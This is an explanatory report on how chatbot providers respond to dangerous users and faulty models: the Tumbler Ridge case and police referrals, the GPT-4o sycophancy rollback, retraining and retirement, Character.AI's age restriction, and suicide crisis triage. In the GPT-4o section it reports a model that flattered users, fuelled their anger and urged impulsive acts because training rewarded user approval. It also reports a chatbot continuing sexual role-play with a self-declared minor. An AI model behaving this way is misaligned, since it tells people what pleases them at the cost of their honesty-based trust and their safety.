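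Banning the account also meant that OpenAI would get no new messages from it that might change its assessment. While an account is open, a provider can see whether the user moves from general anger to a named school, or loses interest. June was therefore OpenAI's best opportunity to decide whether to refer the user to the police. The ban made that decision more important, though the company may have felt that banning the account dealt with the problem.

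OpenAI could have left the account open and monitored it. Investigators sometimes prefer this because it preserves evidence, but it would also have let a potentially violent person keep using the chatbot while a private company secretly monitored them. A provider should do this only briefly and with the police already involved. Without a police referral, closing the account was probably still better than leaving it open. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was taking no further action.

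### The second account

A ban works only as well as the provider can recognise the person if they return. A provider can compare sign-up details, payment information and devices, but someone who changes these may look like a new customer. Stricter matching can block the wrong people, such as a brother who uses the same family computer. Requiring everybody to show identification would make bans much harder to evade, but it would attach legal names to the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

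OpenAI's failure here is still hard to excuse entirely. The company found the second account once it had a name, which suggests the account was linked to identifying information. O'Leary did not explain how the search worked or whether the first account held the same details. If it did, a routine comparison might have connected the two accounts months earlier.

She promised to improve the detection of people who return after a ban and to concentrate on the highest-risk offenders. That priority makes sense, because the return of someone banned for planning gun violence is more serious than that of a spammer and should go straight to a human reviewer. The new account shows that the person is persistent, and it lets the provider see their activity again, which the ban had prevented. OpenAI also committed to periodically reviewing how sensitive its automated detection of violence should be.

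She could also have gone to another company's chatbot, which OpenAI's detection system can't monitor, however good it is. Research on social platforms offers better evidence on where banned users go.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

Making bans quicker and harder to evade helps only when the provider has banned the right person. If it has misread someone, such as a crime novelist or a researcher who studies school shootings, better detection of second accounts keeps that person from returning with a new one, so an appeal is the only way back.

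Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, which suggests that it wrongly bans many accounts. Some reversals may be second chances for people who broke a rule, but most presumably correct a mistake.

The true number of mistakes could be far higher, because so few people appealed. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, mistakes would make up about 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans. If users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. Both assumptions are unlikely, because many innocent people will give up and open an account elsewhere, and people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

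Because these totals cover bans of every kind, they can't show how often a provider wrongly bans somebody for violence. Those errors need separate figures because the accusation is more serious, and because a person who learns that a company considers them a potential killer may be reluctant to dispute it with a stranger.

A successful appeal also reverses only the ban. If OpenAI has already reported the account to the police, restoring it doesn't remove the report from police files. OpenAI should therefore tell the police when it reverses such a ban.

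### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Nobody has shown that a call would have prevented it, and no court has tested the claim.

Officers would have had eight months to visit the home, speak to the family and check for weapons, and health services might have become involved. A call to the police would also have created a record, so a later worry from a teacher or relative would not have looked isolated.

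But the teenager might have denied everything, and the police might have had no legal ground to act. They might have investigated and closed the file by August. In June, she may not yet have formed the plan she carried out in February. Even in a well-run investigation, police can lose track of someone over eight months.

Uncertainty about whether a report would have helped matters much more for legal responsibility than for deciding what a provider should do next time. A provider never knows in advance whether a report will prevent anything. It has to weigh the chance that police can help against the harm of reporting a user who was only talking. When reviewers have read the conversation and believe the threat is credible, calling the police seems right even though it may not help.

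Altman later apologized to the town and accepted that, at least in retrospect, OpenAI should have acted differently. Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* quotes the premier, David Eby, calling the apology "grossly insufficient".

### Who else a provider can tell

Telling the police is the most drastic way to involve an outsider. OpenAI has since built several ways to alert someone closer to the user, but none existed when it banned Van Rootselaar.

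| Alert | Who receives it | What triggers it | Main gap | Available in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress alert | Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's | Possible acute distress, after human review | Families have to link the accounts first | No, introduced in autumn 2025 |
| Notice of a ban | Parents with a linked account | A teenager's ban for breaking the rules on violence | As above, and the teenager may open an unlinked account | No, announced in July 2026 |
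| Trusted contact | A friend or relative whom an adult user has chosen | Worrying talk of self-harm, after human review | The user must opt in, and plans to harm others fall outside it | No, introduced in 2026 |
| Referral | Police | Imminent and credible risk to others | Depends on the provider's threshold, and nobody can take it back | Yes |

Parents who receive a distress alert from OpenAI can't read the chat. OpenAI sends them only what they need to support the teenager's safety, by email, text message and phone notification. In July, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that parents would also be told about bans. This fixes an obvious gap in the older system, under which a teenager could lose an account for planning violence without OpenAI telling the parents.

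A notice like this might have helped in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar was 17 or had recently turned 18 when OpenAI banned her, and someone at home might have been able to lock up a weapon or get her to a doctor. But her mother was one of the people she killed. A parent may be the best person to help and also the person in most danger, so a provider that sees a threat against the family should not notify a parent instead of calling the police.

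A notice that says only that a teenager has broken rules on violence can also put the teenager at risk, because the parent may be violent or may punish a child who needs help. An automatic email is good enough for telling a parent that an account has closed. In a serious case, such as when a child may be planning to kill somebody, a human reviewer should write the message or at least choose what it contains.

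The trusted contact concerns self-harm, so it would not have covered this case. Extending it to violence would be awkward because few people planning an attack would nominate someone to stop them, though a person frightened by their own violent thoughts might.

For Canada, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the police, so that referrals reach the right officers quickly. She also said ChatGPT would direct users to help in their own country or region. Both are worth having, but direct contact with the RCMP makes no difference when OpenAI decides not to refer a case.

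### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made about two referrals a day to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company says they are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company published the number with no earlier quarter to compare it with. It did not break the total down by country or agency, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or count the arrests and charges that followed.

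A total like this doesn't show whether the new threshold works. Two hundred referrals would be a great success if they stopped 50 attacks, but alarming if 190 of them sent officers to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers. It would help most to know how many referrals police considered worth pursuing and how many they closed as harmless. OpenAI would need the police to report back, which they won't always do, but even partial figures from one country would be better than none.

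OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral must have come before the quarter that OpenAI was counting.

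He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The case is unresolved, and a threat to an eight-year-old justified an urgent response. But if the lawyer is right about the records, OpenAI left out evidence that could count for or against him. The replies might show ChatGPT playing along with a fictional story, encouraging a man who was losing control, or warning him repeatedly while he persisted. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation for the police to tell which of these happened.

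### Privacy, false alarms and the people who read the chats

The 54 days in detention show how badly a referral can harm someone before any court has decided whether the accusation is true. Even a brief police visit may be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, and an innocent user may find it hard to explain an unpleasant conversation taken out of context. The risk also depends on which police receive the report. A provider with users worldwide will sometimes deal with a force that treats political anger as a violent threat, so a breakdown by country matters.

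Referrals to police also affect people the police never visit. Someone with unwanted thoughts about hurting a baby may have no intention of acting and badly need to tell someone. If they believe a chatbot reports such thoughts, they have a good reason to keep quiet. Publishing a clear threshold, with examples of conversations that don't meet it, would reassure some of these users. It would also show a would-be attacker what to leave out, so the examples should describe innocent situations and say little about the exact signals reviewers look for.

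Reading a conversation is a smaller intrusion than reporting it, but users may not expect either. OpenAI limits which reviewers can see user information and binds them to confidentiality. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. A user who objects to safety reviewers seeing a chat about despair may be surprised that someone might read it to improve a product, a purpose much harder to justify than safety.

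In August 2025 OpenAI described the people who handle users planning to harm others as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through. One worker, whom the story calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

The two referrals a day are a small part of the work. Staff also have to read the flagged conversations that turn out to be film scripts, history essays or bad jokes. If OpenAI makes its software more sensitive without hiring more reviewers, a dangerous conversation may wait longer in the queue. A tired reviewer who has already dismissed 300 false alarms that day may also dismiss a real threat.

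A shortage of reviewers does not seem to have been the decisive problem in Van Rootselaar's case, since reviewers did read the conversations and their employer then had to decide what to do. More staff would help with accounts that nobody reaches in time, but would not have changed a decision that rested on the threshold.

### Should the law require a call?

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He objects that the people checking the safety systems also make money from them. A legal duty to report violent threats would take away some of the companies' discretion.

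Such a duty would have to be narrow. If a company faces heavy penalties for a missed threat and none for a mistaken report, its lawyers will want to report everything. The police would then receive thousands of ugly but harmless conversations and would have to search them for anyone as dangerous as Van Rootselaar. A more useful rule would require a report only when trained reviewers have found a credible threat to life. It would also protect honest mistakes and require companies to publish how many reports turned out to be groundless.

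Even a narrow reporting rule could backfire if it applies only when a company's reviewers find a credible threat, because the company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. A duty to report therefore has to come with some duty to detect, which means legally requiring companies to scan private conversations. People who strongly favour mandatory reporting may be much less comfortable with this scanning.

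### Where the lawsuits stand

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They claim negligence for failing to report the user after the June flag and accuse the defendants of aiding and abetting the attack, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints on 2 September. The next day Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

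On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected its review team's advice to contact the RCMP, and that the company's promised protections were inadequate and unenforced. The province would use any money it wins to support the town, including by building a new school. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat records.

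In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a lawyer who blogs as kylaleelawyer writes that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. One is causation, because the province has to connect a decision in a California office to a shooting eight months later, with a second account and several human decisions in between.

OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. In September it asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It said that the witnesses and records are there, and that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful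 death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to throw out all 41 lawsuits, which by then included one from the local school district. They argue that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US constitution, protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument fits a complaint about what ChatGPT wrote better than a complaint that OpenAI didn't call the police.

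The defendants argue that they had no duty to warn anyone, including the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, whom California law can require to protect people threatened by a patient. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company that has humans review a threat should have some duty of its own.

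OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The shooter's ChatGPT conversations will become public, The Canadian Press reported on 5 December in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled in California on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not shown compelling reasons to keep the conversations sealed. She also rejected their argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, and set the release for 8 December. Tactical advice, guidance on making weapons or explosives,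 and some identifying information will stay hidden, as the plaintiffs had requested. Outsiders should then be able to judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

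## GPT-4o: rolling back, retraining and retiring a model

Banning a user or referring them to the police doesn't change the replies that other users get, so if the model is at fault, the provider has to change it. OpenAI has tried three ways of doing this. In April 2025 it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. Over the following months it trained the successor, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and withdrew it again in February 2026.

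### An update that users liked too much

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. The update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o very sycophantic. When a user jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which is much more dangerous than praising a bad business idea.

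OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each of the model's replies by combining several reward signals, which cover whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on the weight OpenAI gives each signal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply about the café scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if quality counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if the two count equally. A change in weighting can therefore favor flattery even if nobody intends it.

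The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

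Some staff had noticed the problem before the release. According to the New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI tried several candidate versions on a small share of users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI released HH anyway because the test results were good, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

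OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, although Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022 and OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction not to flatter. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later analysed Allan Brooks's chats, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

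A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor test for sycophancy. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who received sycophantic replies felt more justified in their actions and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated the replies more highly and trusted the chatbot more. Staff whose job was to chat with HH were therefore better placed to judge it than users who enjoyed using it.

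### Back to the previous version in about a day

OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had withdrawn HH about four days after releasing it to everyone.

This is very fast for a change affecting hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT's models run on computers that OpenAI controls, so no user had to install or return anything.

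The rollback's weakness was that it restored GG, a version from late March that Altman counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed HH, an unusually bad version, but the harm in the best-known cases happened under versions that OpenAI considered normal. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, and Allan Brooks began his three weeks with ChatGPT about a week after the rollback.

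OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle changes. The promise to block a release on qualitative evidence matters most, because it would have stopped HH.

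### Retraining with clinicians

Training a safer replacement took much longer. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented the work to colleagues in June. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. OpenAI updated it in early October, more than five months after the rollback.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the October work, which covered three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, defining what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. Outside experts reviewed these definitions. OpenAI then trained the model towards the good replies and measured how often it still fell short.

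More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, and others rated its replies or advised on the approach. For the final comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models.

| Area | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share of good replies on hard cases, as judged by software, earlier GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
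|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI's headline figure was a 65–80% fall in replies that did not fully meet its own guide. The figure is an estimate from conversations that are rare and hard to find, and the replies counted may include slightly clumsy ones as well as dangerous ones. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the fall to other new safeguards as well as the retrained model.

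The clinicians' figures are more convincing because people with relevant training made the judgements. They show a 39% fall in undesired replies, so if GPT-4o had failed in 50 of 100 hard cases, the new model would still fail in about 30. The software's scores imply a much larger gain for severe symptoms, with failures dropping from 73% to 8%. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also based the training and the automated scoring on the same guides, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in a clinician's judgement.

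The clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable. Their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but far from a settled standard. A model trained on their judgements will follow something like the average clinical opinion, and some competent clinicians will dislike the result.

One of OpenAI's sample replies shows how this can happen. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model answers that it wants to add to human company, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to keep chatting and to compliment the chatbot. A therapist might defend the question as a way to learn what the person is missing. Both readings are reasonable, but the model has to apply one of them to every user.

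### What outside tests found

Researchers outside OpenAI also found improvement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition. It still could not recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

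In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. They ran 14 scripted ten-turn conversations about mental health or companionship five times each on every model. Software scored each of the 2,100 replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

GPT-5-mini recognised crises better than GPT-4o, with an average score of 9.20 against 8.41. The most serious difference, which the averages don't show, came when a 17-year-old began to describe harming themselves. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. With a lonely retired person who was growing dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth turn.

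If the scores are right, GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting danger but somewhat worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. On avoiding such advice, it averaged 9.28 to GPT-4o's 9.70, and with a user who had panic attacks it scored 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68. GPT-4o tended to send such people to a doctor, while GPT-5-mini was more likely to advise them itself.

The scoring software belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and no clinicians checked its scores. The users were scripted, so they could not react to what the model wrote. The study is good evidence that a newer model can get worse on one kind of safety while improving on another, but weaker evidence of how large either change is in ordinary use. Later models also have mixed records. GPT-5.2 grew more cautious with the fictional Lee, while GPT-5.4 did worse when it had to continue a long, unhealthy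 chat.

### Taking GPT-4o away, twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After strong protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their projects and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

After the reversal, the people who went out of their way to choose GPT-4o were probably those most attached to it, so some of the users who most needed good safeguards stayed with a model that had weaker ones. In September, OpenAI reduced this risk by routing sensitive messages to another model, which angered many of the same users.

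On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Most users could not have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. And 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, the service through which developers build its models into their own software, after retiring it from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were making their own replacements. This displacement can take attached users to places without ChatGPT's helpline messages, alerts or human reviewers.

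### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on another model, and another user wished they had been able to say goodbye.

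Lai also found that 27.7% of the posts complaining about losing the choice of model made arguments about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. The posts about choice did not contain significantly more language of grief. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that offering notice and options would ease users' anger more than their grief.

The second withdrawal gives this some support. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, yet the protest was larger. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said nothing else could equally replace it. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about what to use instead.

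Both samples consist of people who had joined a campaign, so they can't show how the average ChatGPT user felt. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of about four and ten posts per account, and a few very active people may have written a large share. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the protesters were mourning, to sort the posts. Neither study measured whether anyone's mental health got worse after the model was gone.

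Users of other chatbots had reacted in similar ways. Replika is an app in which people create an AI friend or partner. According to a case study by Ciriello and colleagues that Lai summarises, when Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described the change as their companion's death. Banks, whose work Lai also discusses, studied the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as somebody who had died.

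Wu reports that Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users, later followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks, and found that the relationships mostly formed gradually. These samples are too small to show how common strong attachment is, but the findings suggest that a provider has time to notice it before having to withdraw a model.

Users of the newer models often called them cold, but Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy between the three models, which all averaged between 8.73 and 8.83. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable and that people remembered its best moments. A simpler possibility is that users missed its humour, enthusiasm or flattery, which a clinical empathy score need not measure.

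The grief over GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a model can hurt vulnerable users even when the replacement is safer. It doesn't show that OpenAI should have kept the model, because the people who can't bear to lose a chatbot may be the very users the company worries about. Lai recommends planned endings, with archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. Archives seem the safest option, because they preserve what the user valued without letting an unsafe model write more replies.

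### Character.AI: closing open-ended chat to everyone under 18

A provider can also leave the model in place and restrict a whole group of users. Character.AI, an app with millions of user-made AI characters, did this after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. A Florida mother filed one of them after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with the app's chatbots and killed himself.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit in steps. It would also introduce a new system for checking ages. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), people under 18 made up about 10% of the app's 20 million users, or around 2 million.

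The company said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content controls work perfectly. If the danger comes from the hours teenagers spend chatting and the attachment they form, filtering out faulty replies won't remove it, and limiting the chat makes more sense.

Nearly four weeks of shrinking limits was a gentler ending than GPT-4o's users got in August, but it may still have been hard on the heaviest users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) cites reports of teenagers who spent as long as seven hours a day on the app, so the first limit would have cut their use by more than two thirds.

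There is little evidence on the ban's effects, and it does not show whether teenagers became safer. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* calls the app's enforcement of age limits weak because a child can sign up with a false age, and says that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Some of that may describe the app before the new age checks. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise from child safety advocates and doubts about the planned age verification.

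Some users thought age restrictions on companion chatbots were too broad. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user says that many teenagers use these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Another reports that a chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user had said they were underage. That failure helps to explain why a company might give up on narrower rules, even though teenagers would then lose the benefits the first user describes.

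A rule based on age also doesn't cover adults. A lonely 45-year-old man can still talk to the same characters for unlimited hours, while a 17-year-old who wrote harmless fantasy stories loses the chats. Changing the model would affect both.

### Charging the fault to the model

OpenAI's training produced a model that fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Users had not caused this, so suspending those who got into trouble would have punished them for a defect in the product and left the same model answering everyone else.

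The same principle should apply to a user's record. Suppose a man complains about his boss and the model spends an hour agreeing that he should be furious. His messages may become far more violent than they would have been otherwise. If the provider later discovers that the model was fuelling users' anger, it should review the warnings and suspensions from that period and cancel those the model helped cause.

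A product can be defective even if it injures only a minority, so the fact that most people used HH without coming to harm doesn't show that the trouble lay with a few fragile users. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public knows that some of its customers will be unwell. A more serious objection is that a user whom the model has misled may still endanger other people, and the provider may then have to restrict the account or call the police as well as fix the model.

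### Can a provider recall a chatbot?

In December 2025, US state attorneys general applied the idea of a defective product to chatbots. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says the group wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI's owner, and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

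In their letter, the Attorneys General (2025) asked companies to use "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success" if they could not otherwise stop dangerous sycophantic or delusional replies. Their template was the recall checklist of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles dangerous household goods. They blamed the problem partly on giving user feedback too much influence in training, and cited OpenAI's account of its April update.

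The attorneys general made other requests that would make a recall more useful. They asked companies to publish how quickly they respond to harmful replies, for example within 24 hours for high-risk ones, to tell users directly if they had been exposed to such replies, and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. Such letters have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out, but the signatories warned that companies might already be breaking state laws, which attorneys general can enforce in court.

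Recalling a hosted chatbot is in some ways easier than recalling a toaster. OpenAI replaced HH for everyone in a day, while a manufacturer has to find its customers and persuade them to stop using the thing. (A model that people have downloaded is much harder to recall, because the copies are out of the developer's hands.)

OpenAI's rollback lacked the notice that normally comes with a recall. The company published two explanations, but a person who had quit a job on HH's advice might never have read either. It would have helped to put a short message in the affected chats saying that the model had been too agreeable that week and that the user should reconsider any big decision. OpenAI also needed a safe version to go back to. A recall procedure should therefore require the provider to keep an older version that has passed tests for the fault in question, even if it is worse at mathematics.

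### Slow to arrive, and hard to get right for everyone

Altman and other leaders received the first strange emails about ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI released the retrained GPT-5 that it credits with its large improvements in October. During those seven months, a user in trouble depended on faster remedies, such as a better reply, a new chat or another person.

Retraining also changes the product for people who never had a problem. The newer models' tone bothered enough of them to become a business concern. In October 2025, Nick Turley told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end.

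OpenAI has since restored some of the warmth. It let users choose a friendlier style and adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to users who missed GPT-4o. In January 2026 it promised to reduce needless refusals and preachy replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.3 Instant also reflects user feedback on tone and conversational flow.

Most of this is reasonable, since a chatbot that lectures people will drive some of them to a less careful competitor. But user approval also made HH look like the best candidate in April 2025. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance before a release, but these tests will protect users only if it is willing to hold back a version that people like.

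## Suicide crisis services: choosing the least intrusive response that works

Retraining takes months, which is too slow to help a user who may die tonight. Crisis lines and emergency departments decide every day how to respond to people at risk of suicide, often within minutes and without knowing the person. Their rules are to start with the mildest step that could keep the person safe and to use force only after milder steps have failed. Researchers have tested several of these steps in studies that counted suicide attempts and deaths, but hardly any evidence of this kind exists for refusals, ended chats or bans.

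### Six questions and three levels of response

Many hospitals use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale to assess how serious a person's suicidal thoughts are. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* describes it as a series of plain questions that anyone can ask. The short version for emergency departments, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has six questions.

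Staff first ask whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and whether they have thought of killing themselves. If they have had thoughts of killing themselves, staff ask whether they have considered how, had any intention of acting, or started to work out a plan. Staff ask everyone the last question, about past suicidal behaviour and how recent it was. This helps them identify someone who truthfully denies having suicidal thoughts in the past month but made an attempt six weeks ago.

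FPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, links the answers to these actions:

| Answers | Level | What the emergency department does |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to be dead, or suicidal thoughts with no method in mind | Low | Arranges mental health care for after the visit |
| Thoughts about a method but no intent, or suicidal behaviour more than three months ago | Moderate | Considers calling in a mental health specialist during the visit and takes safety precautions |
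| Some intent to act, with or without a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months | High | Alerts the responsible medical provider |

Even people in the lowest row are offered care. A chatbot that gives the same helpline number to people in all three rows ignores differences that a hospital would act on. McBain and colleagues found chatbots least consistent on intermediate-risk questions, where asking the user one more question could give the model a lot of information.

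None of the 13 studies reviewed in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide, though some people worry that asking plants the idea.

### Collaboration first, emergency services last

People in the United States who call, text or chat with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline reach counsellors at more than 200 local centres. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor does a fuller safety assessment. If the person has harmed themselves that day, the counsellor checks whether a suicide attempt is in progress.

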